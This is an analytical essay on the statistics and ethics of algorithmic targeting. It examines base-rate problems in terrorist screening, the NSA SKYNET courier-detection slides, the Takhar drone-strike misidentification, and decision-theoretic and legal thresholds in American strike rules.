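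The National Research Council's 2008 committee, which rejected the automated identification of terrorists, put more weight on missing ground truth. A bank can correct its model by asking customers whether a payment was genuine, but intelligence analysts rarely learn for certain whether a person they suspected was a terrorist. The committee expected searches for anything unusual to yield more false leads than any agency could follow. It thought that searches for a pattern analysts already had reason to connect with an attack could uncover real plots, provided that officials treated a match as a reason to investigate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a later paper by Erbacher and colleagues, returns to Axelsson's analysis and argues that researchers should examine false positives as closely as correct detections.

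### The argument from rarity

The usual argument against screening is that most flags will be wrong because members of the target class are rare, every test produces some false positives, and the system screens everyone.

The conclusion does not quite follow. At a base rate of 0.1%, a system with a false positive rate of one in a million could still produce false positives, but nearly all its flags would be right. The argument also requires that the system wrongly flags more non-members than it correctly flags members. If the system misses half the members at that base rate, this is true whenever its false positive rate is above about 1 in 2,000. Most classifiers that work on messy data about human behaviour probably have higher false positive rates than that, but somebody has to measure the rate for each system, as the NSA tried to do for SKYNET.

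With that premise added, the argument is sound for a search of a whole population in which members are rare. Defenders of screening have mostly accepted this and replied that no sensible agency would search that way.

### Where members are common

One reply is that armies search selected areas, where armed groups may be more common. In some districts one man in ten may belong to one, and there 92% of the men flagged by the invented classifier would be members. Jonas and Harper allowed for this, exempting data "already known to reflect a high incidence of actual terrorist information" from their objection. Ted Senator, a data-mining specialist at the contractor SAIC, noted in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) that airline passengers are no more likely than anyone else to be dangerous, whereas people already in an intelligence database are there because something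 drew attention to them. Pattern matching is therefore more promising in the database.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it depends on knowing the base rate, which has to be estimated because there is no census of militants. If an officer believes that 10% of a district's men are militants and the true figure is 1%, precision is 50% instead of 92%. The estimate may also inherit the biases of whoever collected the data. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, raised this problem about tools that predict whether offenders will be arrested again. The same tool makes different errors for Black and white Americans because their re-arrest rates differ, even without any fault in the algorithm, but those rates themselves partly reflect how police have treated each group. Likewise, an army will have found more suspects in a district it has watched for years than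 in one it ignored.

The false positive rate may also rise with the base rate. People who live among militants share mosques, shops, relatives and WhatsApp groups with them, so they resemble militants in the data more than people elsewhere do. If the hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 5% of non-members in the dangerous district instead of 0.5%, its likelihood ratio there falls from 100 to 10 and its precision from 92% to about 53%.

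Narrowing the population raises precision only if it adds information the score has not already used. Suppose an officer tells the system to consider only adult men, who make up a quarter of the population. If all the members are men, the base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, and precision seems to rise from 9% to 29%. But if the model already gave women and children low scores, all 4,995 non-members it flagged were men, so they stay on the list and precision stays at 9%. A commander can also raise the base rate by widening the definition of a member, which relabels people whose conduct has not changed.

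### A flag as a lead

Taipale's main defence was that a flag only tells investigators where to look. On this view, a list that is 9% members is a success, because members are about 90 times as common on it as in the population. Businesses make money from much weaker lists. According to Jonas and Harper, more than 90% of the people a retailer picks for a mailing never buy anything, and each mistake costs about a dollar. Courts have also accepted low precision when the intrusion is limited. Taipale cited *United States v. Lopez*, a 1971 case in which a federal court approved using a behavioural profile to choose which airline passengers to search, though only 6% of those chosen were armed.

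This argument is consistent with most flags being wrong, but it depends on the claim that wrong flags are a minor burden. That is true only if there are few enough of them and the follow-up does little harm. Jonas and Harper thought the demand on investigators' time was prohibitive by itself, because every false lead takes time from a real one. Harper (2007), testifying to the same Senate committee as Taipale on the same day, added that innocent people would come under investigation for lawful behaviour. Computer security has a similar dilemma. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of how firms should respond to alarms, observed that acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposed rules for how long to wait before responding.

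Whether Seisint's list was accurate enough depends on its use. If anyone had been able to produce it in August 2001, a list of 1,200 names that included five hijackers would have been a remarkable starting point for detectives, but arresting everyone on it would have been a scandal.

The defenders of data mining knew this and accounted for it. Taipale wanted the technology used only for investigation, never to trigger serious consequences automatically. Senator wrote that a pattern match is rarely, if ever, the basis for any consequential action, "nor should it be." The National Research Council's committee ruled out arrest, search or the denial of rights on the strength of a data-mining result alone. None of them was writing about air strikes, but a strike is far more consequential than an arrest or a search. Their defence therefore covers a military system only to the extent that someone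 investigates a flagged person before the strike. If an officer approves a name in seconds, the strike in effect rests on the match alone, and the argument from rarity applies in full.

### Adding evidence

The strongest reply to the argument from rarity is that likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a second, independent classifier with the same error rates as the invented one checks everyone the first has flagged. The odds that a flagged person is a member rise from 100:999 to 10,000:999, which raises precision from 9% to about 91%. However, the two classifiers together find only 250 of the 1,000 members.

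Senator used this to answer the charge of "too many false positives", which he thought assumed a single-stage system. In his example, an agency looking for the 3,000 members among 300 million people first picks out a high-risk 5% of the population, in which members are ten times as common. It then applies two independent classifiers, one 99% accurate and the other 99.9%. If "ten times" means ten times the national rate, the high-risk group contains 1,500 members among 15 million people. The first classifier leaves about 1,485 members and 150,000 others. The second leaves about 1,480 members and 150 others, which raises precision from about 1% to about 91%. The classifiers are never applied to the 1,500 members outside the high-risk group, and Senator relied on tracing links from known members to find them.

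This result depends on the two classifiers being independent, meaning that the non-members wrongly flagged by the first are no likelier than other non-members to be wrongly flagged by the second. Classifiers that use the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second classifier wrongly passes 10% of the people the first wrongly flagged, instead of 0.1%. The final list then has 1,480 members and 15,000 others, and precision is back to 9%. A human reviewer is also a second test, and his review is only as useful as the new evidence he examines.

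Jensen and colleagues thought the critics wrongly assumed that a system would treat each person as unconnected to the others, give only yes-or-no answers and go through the data once. They simulated 1,000 groups of five people, and in 2% of the groups all five belonged to the target class. Each person got a noisy score and a handful of links, half of them to people in the same group. A second pass then replaced each score with the average of the person's own score and their contacts' scores. This made the system better at telling members of the target class from non-members at every threshold. Non-members with unusually high scores usually had low-scoring contacts, which lowered their average, and members with low scores usually had high-scoring contacts, which raised theirs.

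The result is real, but it is less encouraging for a search of a whole population than it looks. One person in 50 in the simulation belonged to the target class, while the same paper estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 people in the United States were potential terrorists. Its main measure of success averages performance over all thresholds, but a search for rare people can use only the strictest. The paper also states its assumptions openly. Averaging does not help find a militant who works alone, and members who know about the system can avoid contacting one another. Most seriously, the simulated errors were random, whereas real relatives and neighbours share the habits that mislead a classifier. The second pass could then raise the scores of an entire innocent family, because each relative's mistaken score would seem to confirm the others.

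The former drone operator said that the two sources behind an American strike were often both NSA data. Two intercepts of one phone are little better than one as evidence of who is holding it. Similarly, the call records, journeys and saved phone numbers of the reporter who interviews militants would all look suspicious because of his job, and an analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios would be wrongly treating them as independent evidence.

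## Metadata targeting and the SKYNET slides

American forces used phone data in their drone campaigns to locate people officials had already decided to kill, and they also searched a whole country's phone records for people nobody yet suspected. The most famous official remark on the subject could refer to either use.

On 1 April 2014 Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, debated the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. Cole argued that metadata, the record of who called whom, when and from where, is very revealing even without the words spoken. He quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who had said that with enough metadata "you don't really need content." According to Cole's account, as quoted by Durusau, Hayden called this "absolutely correct" and added, "We kill people based on metadata." *Ex-NSA Chief*, a short news summary, reports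 that Hayden excluded the records collected on Americans from this statement.

Hayden was in a position to know, and he was conceding the point to an opponent, so the remark is good evidence that metadata played a part in strikes. But he had left the CIA in early 2009, and he didn't explain whether metadata was used to choose the people who died or only to locate them.

### Following a phone

The Intercept's 2014 article on the NSA and drones was mainly about finding people. Its chief source was the former drone operator who described targets with 16 SIM cards. He said that the military or the CIA would order a strike based on a phone's activity and location, without using informants to confirm who had it, according to the extract in Truthdig's *Greenwald and Scahill Launch First Look Media With NSA-Drone Story*. He called the programme "death by unreliable metadata". The NSA's tracking unit,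 Geo Cell, sometimes helped with strikes without knowing whether the person carrying the phone was the intended target, according to the passage quoted in The Brooks Review's *The NSA’s Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (2014).

This is one anonymous man's testimony, and it includes no error rate. An NSA document published with the article confirms part of the method, describing a new algorithm for locating phones from a Predator drone under a project called GILGAMESH. Schneier noted in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that the technique fails if the target switches his phone off.

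The best-documented error of this kind happened in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan, on 2 September 2010, when missiles hit a car in an election convoy and killed ten people. Clark (2011) investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul. *The Takhar attack* draws on interviews with survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible.

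The unit's search started with a prisoner in American custody, whose information led analysts to his relative Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy governor for Takhar. They mapped the phones around Amin. According to emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, which quotes Clark's report at length, analysts concluded that a SIM card in Kabul, whose number Amin had been calling, had been passed to Amin himself, and that he was now using the alias Zabet Amanullah. The phone actually belonged to a real man named Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning for a relative running for parliament.

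In the operator's examples the phone had left its owner's hands. In Takhar the owner still had his phone, but analysts had attached the wrong identity to it. Clark's officers told her that they were not tracking a name but "targeting the telephones", which suggests they saw no need to check the name. The records were ambiguous, because calls between the same numbers could come from two men who knew each other or from a man who had acquired his friend's SIM card.

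NATO insisted that it had killed the right man. In NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), its spokesman said that several sources of intelligence confirmed this and that the unit had tracked the target for nearly six months. The military said it had conclusive proof but couldn't release it. Clark's case is much stronger. Michael Semple, a specialist on the Taliban, interviewed Amin alive in Pakistan and found that he matched the personal details the Americans held. Amin also said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, passport stamps showed that Amanullah was in India, where he was having medical treatment, when analysts believed their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. Clark thought that any local official could have corrected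 the mistake, which six months of tracking one phone had not exposed.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The SKYNET slides, dated 5 June 2012, describe the other use of metadata, the search for unknown people. An NSA team wanted to know whether it could use the phone habits of a few known couriers to find others who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, noted that the CIA had located Osama bin Laden by using calling patterns to track one of his couriers.

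The SKYNET analysis scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. It deliberately ignored contact with known suspects and relied on behaviour. Using call records from major Pakistani phone companies, the team calculated 80 features for each phone, covering its daily routine, social network and travel. One feature was the number of different mobile phone cells a phone had used, which was higher for couriers' phones than for typical ones. A companion presentation, also published by The Intercept, lists other signs that analysts searched for, such as receiving calls but never making them, often changing SIM cards or handsets, switching off frequently, and overnight trips. Many of these habits have ordinary explanations. Traders may travel for work, and people short of phone credit may let others call them.

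The team had seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM identity, all belonging to known couriers. It cross-validated its methods by setting aside one pair at a time, training on the other six, and checking how highly the missing one scored. For comparison, it drew 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target.

Its first method averaged the known couriers' features into a typical profile and scored each phone by its distance from that profile. This worked badly, because to catch half the couriers, one version had to flag 20% of the random phones and another 43%. Performance had been better in earlier tests, but became "much worse" when the team changed the comparison group to phones that had stayed in the region. The known couriers had stayed there too, so the new group was probably harder to tell apart from them.

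The second method was a random forest, which builds many decision trees and trains each on a random part of the data. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and a phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. The forest flagged only 0.18% of the random phones when the threshold was set so that it missed half the couriers, a condition the slide's heading states ("if we're allowed to miss half of them").

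Seven examples are very few, so the team searched intelligence reports in an NSA database called Anchory for the word "courier", took the phone numbers, and kept mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data lowered the false positive rate to 0.008% at the same miss rate, according to the slides. But the label was looser, since a phone number can appear in a report containing the word "courier" because its owner is a courier, has met one, or has made an analyst wonder whether he is one.

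### How many false flags

Across 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% means 99,000 false flags, and 0.008% means 4,400. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly derived 99,000 from the higher rate, but SiliconANGLE (2016) paired it with the lower one, overstating the false flags at that rate by a factor of more than 20. Both numbers count phones, so the number of people flagged would be smaller if some carried more than one.

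The estimate of 4,400 false flags is rough. A rate of 0.008% is 8 phones in 100,000, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a count of 8 is about 3.5 to 15.8, or 1,900 to 8,700 false flags in the whole population. That range reflects only chance in which phones were sampled. It leaves out uncertainty in the threshold, which depended on the scores of seven couriers and would have been different with another seven.

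The miss rate is even less certain. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the team must have interpolated or averaged to get 50%. If the forest missed three of the seven, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 82%. The seven pairs may also not represent seven men. If one courier had two of the SIM cards, setting one aside still left his habits in the training data, and finding him again would be weak evidence that the forest could find a new courier.

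The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were, so precision can be calculated only for assumed numbers of couriers. The table assumes the 50% miss rate is accurate.

| Assumed couriers | Correct flags | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 5% | about 53% |

The improved classifier performed well by ordinary standards, since it was 6,250 times as likely to flag a courier as to flag another person. But 1,000 couriers would account for only one in 55,000 phones, so nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

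The last row also conflicts with the test. If 10,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, about 18 of the 100,000 random phones would too, and the forest should have flagged about nine of them. It flagged only eight random phones. So couriers were rarer than that, the forest missed more than half of them, or most of the "false" positives were real couriers and precision was above 53%. The first explanation is the most likely, because al-Qaeda's senior leaders probably did not use 10,000 couriers. With 1,000 couriers, the sample would contain only about two, and the team's assumption that random phones were innocent would cause little error.

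The team also scored the test by mean reciprocal rank, which divides 1 by each held-out courier's position in the ranking and averages the results. First place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. On this measure the extra training data made the forest slightly worse, lowering its score from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The false positive rate at a 50% miss rate could still improve because it depends on the middle courier, while the reciprocal rank depends mostly on the few nearest the top. If the team tested both versions on the same seven couriers, the middle one probably rose from about 180th place to about ninth while the best-placed ones slipped. The closing slide gives the improved false positive rate but a reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which belongs to the earlier version.

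### Agreement with an existing list

The team then scored all 55 million phones and counted how many of the highest scorers were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had put them under surveillance. The top 500 included 21 tasked phones, 6 of them in the top 100. A random 100 would have contained 0.13 on average, so the forest did 46 times better than chance in the top 100. The team took the 21 as a sign that it was "on the right track".

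The result shows that the scores did better than chance, but it is much weaker evidence that the phones belonged to couriers. The figures expected by chance imply that about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were already under surveillance, and the NSA watches people for many reasons. The visible part of the list includes people it associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

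The surveillance list and the forest were also not independent. NSA analysts already searched call records for phones that travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back, so such travel could both put a phone on the surveillance list and raise its score. If both methods picked out the same innocent lorry driver, the team would have counted him as a success.

Before the team added phone numbers from intelligence reports to the training data, only 5 of the top 500 phones were tasked, and only 1 of the top 100. Afterwards there were 21 and 6. But the NSA was probably already watching the phones in its reports. If the team left them among the 55 million, the forest would have given them high scores because it had trained on them, and some of the 21 would be training examples. The slides don't show whether the team removed them. Even if it did, the model may have learned to find the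 kinds of phones that interest analysts.

The other 479 phones in the top 500 matter more, because the purpose was to find unknown couriers. The team reported "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" among its discoveries. But travel was one of the random forest's inputs, so it can't independently confirm the flags, and the slides record no check against another source.

### The journalist

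According to one slide, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". It ranks his phone first only among those that had made both journeys, though news reports often put him at the top of the whole list. He also had a number in TIDE, an American database of more than a million people with suspected links to terrorism, so the government suspected him before the random forest scored his phone.

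Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The NSA declined to explain the label, and the presentation contains no evidence for it. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, and papers from bin Laden's house suggest that al-Qaeda treated him as a journalist. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but not to involve themselves in how it was run. The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015) quotes Zaidan describing reporters as "some sort of go-between" for parties who are not talking to each other. Couriers are also go-betweens, and like reporters they travel to militants, carry messages away and have reason to be careful with their phones.

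The forest may therefore have worked as designed in his case, since it searched for people who moved and called like couriers, and he did. The mistake was treating this resemblance as evidence of membership. A better model of courier behaviour would probably have scored him just as high.

The slide presents him as an example of what the random forest could do. An existing file listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, so his high score looked correct. If the file was wrong, the score was wrong too, and the team recorded an error as a success. The count of 21 tasked phones is weak evidence for the same reason.

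### Ball's criticism and the replies

The slides attracted little technical criticism until February 2016, when the news site Ars Technica published an analysis under a headline suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which produces statistics on human rights abuses. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. He told Ars Technica that if the team had tested the model on the same records it had trained on, its assessment was "ridiculously optimistic", in a passage that ZME Science reproduced.

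The slides show that the team held out each of the seven couriers before scoring it, which answers the charge of testing on training data for the couriers. They don't show whether the forest was tested on the same random phones it was trained on, out of the 100,000, or on new ones. A forest usually gives a low score to a phone that was labelled as innocent in its training data, so reusing the phones could make the false positive rate look much lower than it was. Standard techniques avoid this problem, and the team may have used one.

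Ball's complaint about the data holds whichever way the team ran the test. Seven couriers can't represent a hidden population, especially when the agency had already found all seven. Couriers who never carried a phone, or who carried one only on routes that looked ordinary, could not be among the examples. A model trained on known couriers is likely to find more people like them, and its miss rate for other couriers could be far above 50%.

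None of this supports the claim, repeated in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, that SKYNET killed thousands. False flags in a test do not show that anyone was killed. Popular Science put the number of people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, a count that includes eight years before the slides. The figure of 4,400 false flags is for a list that the team is not known to have drawn up, since it examined only the top 500.

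*Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016), a blog post prompted by the Ars Technica article, summarised the main replies: the method was a normal way of sifting large datasets, the couriers were leads for tracking an organisation and not likely targets, and the programme was an experiment. The slides support much of this. They call the findings "preliminary" and are about finding couriers, who are useful to an intelligence agency because of where they lead. Neither presentation describes a strike or refers to a kill list. The companion presentation assigns a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports and decide which matter.

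SKYNET may have been more than an experiment, with analysts using its output before anyone had established its error rate. The companion presentation, also from 2012, calls SKYNET a research effort, but it lists the courier models among the tools that processed bulk call records for analysts, alongside a real report on phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore in November 2011. An outside security researcher told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so", but he was guessing, and the agency has never answered questions on the matter.

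Zaidan tried to establish in court that SKYNET was linked to a kill list. In 2018 the judge in *Zaidan v. Trump* rejected the government's argument that he could not rely on a leaked classified document, but dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly alleged that link. The judge noted that he had not alleged a strike on anyone from the SKYNET list. Because the ruling addressed only Zaidan's allegations, before any evidence was heard, it doesn't establish that no link existed. The judge allowed his fellow plaintiff Kareem to continue, but an appeals court dismissed that case too in January 2021 (Klehm 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

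Gerwitz's own objection was that blaming a bad algorithm for the killing implies that better software would save innocent people, and distracts from the officials who decide whom to kill and how much risk to accept. For example, no classifier appears in Clark's account of the Takhar strike. Analysts made a wrong inference about one SIM card, and the people around them had no routine for sending someone to ask who Zabet Amanullah was.

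## Setting the threshold

Officials decide how much risk of a wrongful killing to accept when they set a threshold. In a scoring system the threshold is a number, while rules for strikes usually express it in words, such as "near certainty".

A threshold is easy to confuse with the definition of the target class. Lowering the threshold adds people to the list without changing who counts as a militant. Redefining "militant" to include financiers changes which flags are mistakes, even if the list stays the same, because a flagged financier who was a false positive becomes a correct flag. If engineers then retrain the model on the wider definition, other financiers' scores will rise and the list will grow, even at the same threshold.

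A score of 80 means an 80% chance of membership in a militant group only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the people who score 80 are members. In a hypothetical example, engineers train and test a model on files in which half the people are members, and its scores are calibrated there. Members are then four times as likely as non-members to score 80. In a population where one person in 1,000 is a member, that score raises the odds of membership from 1:999 to 4:999, a chance of about 0.4%. Engineers can correct for this only as well as they can estimate the real base rate. Scores can also be calibrated for a population as a whole but not for a group within it, such as reporters.

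The number of bystanders a commander will accept killing in one strike is a separate limit. It falls under the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose 90% of the people on a list are members, 100 strikes each kill the listed person, and the commander allows up to five bystander deaths per strike. The strikes would kill about 10 nonmembers on the list and up to 500 bystanders. Raising precision to 95% would spare about five nonmembers, while cutting the allowance to four would spare up to 100 bystanders.

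### The cost rule

Decision theory offers a simple way to choose a threshold. Let p be the probability that a man is a member, C1 the cost of killing him if he is not, and C2 the cost of letting him go if he is. A strike has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C2. Striking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

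The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a militant go, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, and if killing an innocent person is a hundred times as bad, it is 99%. A 91% threshold requires at least ten militants for every innocent person among people with the same evidence against them.

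The legal scholars Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, arrived at nearly the same rule from the law of war. They proposed that an attack on an uncertain target is lawful when the value of its intended effect, times the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, times the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon will kill him, and how far his death will bring about the effect. The probability of harm depends on whether the attacker has misidentified him and whether the weapon will kill him. The weapon is as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that factor cancels, leaving the cost rule. C2 is then the value of the intended effect, reduced if the death may not bring it about.

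This makes C2 different for each target. Killing a commander is worth less if a capable deputy will replace him at once. Schmitt and Schauss thought that an attack to disrupt enemy command might be justified despite a significant chance of misidentification, while the same doubt might rule out an attack on a low-level fighter. Under the rule, the threshold should therefore be higher for junior members than for leaders. A single threshold for a whole list is too strict for the leaders, too loose for the junior members, or both.

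The rule also compares only striking with holding fire, when an officer can often wait and find out more. Passing the threshold therefore justifies a strike only when no worthwhile check remains. Suppose that p is 95% and that, under the ten-to-one ratio, letting a member go counts as a loss of 1 and a mistaken strike as a loss of 10. Holding fire has an expected loss of 0.95 and striking has an expected loss of 0.5, so the rule favours a strike. But if another day of surveillance would settle the question, with a 10% risk that the target escapes, waiting has an expected loss of only about 0.1. Attackers also have a legal duty to take all feasible precautions to verify a target.

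### Who pays for a mistake

The cost rule adds costs together as if one person bore them all. A patient considering an operation does bear both the risk of having it and the risk of going without. In a war, a wrongful strike harms the man on the list and his family, while sparing a militant endangers the people he might attack, who are usually on the side carrying out the strikes. Officers on that side estimate both costs, so they have a reason to set C1, the cost of a wrongful strike, too low.

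Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objected that weighing the harms of mistaken decisions can permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. If letting a bomb-maker go is four times as bad as killing an innocent man, the threshold falls to 20%, and an officer may shoot someone who is 80% likely to be innocent. Haque thought this was absurd and blamed it on ignoring the moral difference between killing and letting die. His alternative starts with the minimum requirement that soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone unless they reasonably believe the person is a combatant, whatever the stakes.

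Above that floor, the certainty Haque requires rises as the danger falls. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men are about to attack a much larger number of people, a reasonable belief that they are insurgents is enough. If they are about to attack a group roughly the size of their own, the soldier must be reasonably confident. If they pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque requires "conclusive reason to believe" that they are combatants, with rare exceptions. This requirement would normally apply to a man at home whose name came from a database.

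Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepted a floor but set it at the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not a combatant. She argued that giving further weight to the difference between killing and letting die above that floor counts it twice. Even if it doesn't, she thought the difference mattered little when soldiers owe special duties to one another. The argument from special duties is strongest in a firefight, where hesitation may get a comrade killed. It is much weaker for a list drawn up in an office, and a floor of just over 50% would allow nearly half the names on that list to be wrong.

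A different objection to the cost rule is that statistics alone can't justify killing someone, however good the odds. Suppose 100 men are in a compound and 95 of them are fighters. A sniper who picks one at random has a 95% chance of hitting a fighter but no evidence about the man in his sights. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick that helps to explain what is missing. A belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. In Devitt's example, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building, and by coincidence there really are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, but they would have held it even if the street had been empty. Likewise, the sniper would believe his man was a fighter even if he had picked one of the other five.

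A defender of statistics can reply that all evidence is fallible. If a witness identifies fighters correctly nine times in ten, his evidence is about the particular man, but a soldier who relied on it instead of the 95% figure would kill twice as many innocent people. This is a good reply if the only aim is to reduce errors. But questioning can expose a witness's mistake, while the 95% figure cannot show which five men in a hundred are not fighters.

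Phone scores fall between the two cases, because they use a man's own calls and journeys as well as facts about people like him. They still fail Nozick's test for someone like Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the SKYNET model ranked highly, since his reporting would have produced the same score whether or not he belonged to al-Qaeda. The objection is strongest against evidence that only places someone in a category, such as men of fighting age in a particular district.

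### How much doubt is too much

The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s left the question open. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think someone was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss argue that some doubt must be permissible, since armies have always attacked despite some doubt. An attacker may not act on mere speculation, but governments and experts have adopted different tests for how much more certainty is required.

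Britain applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt", and says the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, attackers should be as certain as they reasonably can be, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "positive identification", which their rules defined as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes Israel as saying that in the 2014 Gaza war it attacked individuals only when it was reasonably certain that they belonged to organised armed groups or were civilians directly participating in hostilities.

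John Merriam, an American lieutenant colonel quoted in the same article, thought the phrase was misleading because "certainty" suggests a fixed amount of evidence, while what is reasonable depends on the situation. A senior commander with time and plenty of intelligence may need something close to certainty, while a soldier under fire needs much less. Just Security concluded that the law itself may require near certainty away from battlefields. By this reasoning, strikes on people whom analysts have studied for weeks need more evidence than most other attacks.

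Schmitt and Schauss describe more definite standards proposed by the law professor Geoffrey Corn. He borrowed them from American law on police searches, where more intrusive searches need stronger evidence. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and their equipment. Attackers would need probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. For irregular fighters outside an area of active hostilities, they would need something like clear and convincing proof.

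Schmitt and Schauss declined to give a number. They wrote their formulas to guide thinking about a decision and warned against applying them mechanically, because nobody can precisely measure the value of an attack or its chance of success. That is reasonable for a platoon commander, who has no figure for the probability that a man digging beside a road is planting a bomb. It is harder to defend for a scoring system, which needs a numerical threshold to produce a list. An officer who sets the threshold at 80 has turned "reasonable certainty" into a number, and he needs to know how many of the people scoring above 80 are members.

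### American rules since 2013

In May 2013 the White House adopted a stricter standard for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Its *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* required near certainty that the intended target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The procedures still allowed attacks on unidentified people if agencies had used all reasonably available resources to identify them and were nearly certain that a lawful target was present. The standards applied "absent extraordinary circumstances", and the president could also exempt a place by declaring it an area of active hostilities. President Donald Trump's administration did this for three parts of Yemen in 2017, according to Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints*.

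Later that year the administration replaced the guidance. Human Rights Watch (2017) noted press reports that the new rules required only reasonable certainty that the target was present. After a judge ordered the government to hand over the text, officials released it in 2021 with parts censored. Biden replaced the 2017 rules in 2022, and Trump reinstated them on 30 January 2025, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that he also widened the range of people commanders could target.

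| | Person belongs to a targetable group | Intended target is present | No non-combatants harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | No separate standard for listed people | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2017 rules, reinstated in 2025 | No standard visible | Censored, reportedly reasonable certainty | Near certainty, with exceptions |
| 2022 memorandum | Near certainty | Censored, probably reasonable certainty | Near certainty |

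The first column covers the question a classifier tries to answer. Until 2022, presidential policy had no explicit standard for it when officials had named the target. Just Security noted that the 2013 guidance left the matter to lower-level military rules. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023), the released text of Biden's rules, required near certainty that a person was a member of an approved group. Officials censored the standard for deciding whether the person under surveillance was the approved individual. The New York Times inferred from the length of the gap that the missing words were "reasonable certainty", in a story archived by News Sniffer, a site that records changes to news articles. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the newspaper that this would be notable because misidentification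 had been a persistent problem for 20 years.

Loosening the middle standard does not necessarily break the law. Just Security gave the example of a house full of enemy fighters, whom an army may attack whether or not the leader it is targeting is there. The risk is greater when the attacker knows little about the others in the house.

The final standard depends on who counts as a non-combatant. Woods (2013) reported that the White House's public summary excluded from that group anyone who was part of a "belligerent party to an armed conflict". The more broadly officials define a belligerent party, the fewer people the standard protects.

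The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for U.S. Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2021), the released text of the 2017 rules, also permitted "variations" from the standards. Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* reported that Biden's officials reviewed the plans for particular countries and found that they often kept the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill women or children, but required only reasonable certainty for civilian men. Thomas Bossert, who helped produce the rules, said that he stood by them and that they reflected the law of war and the threat.

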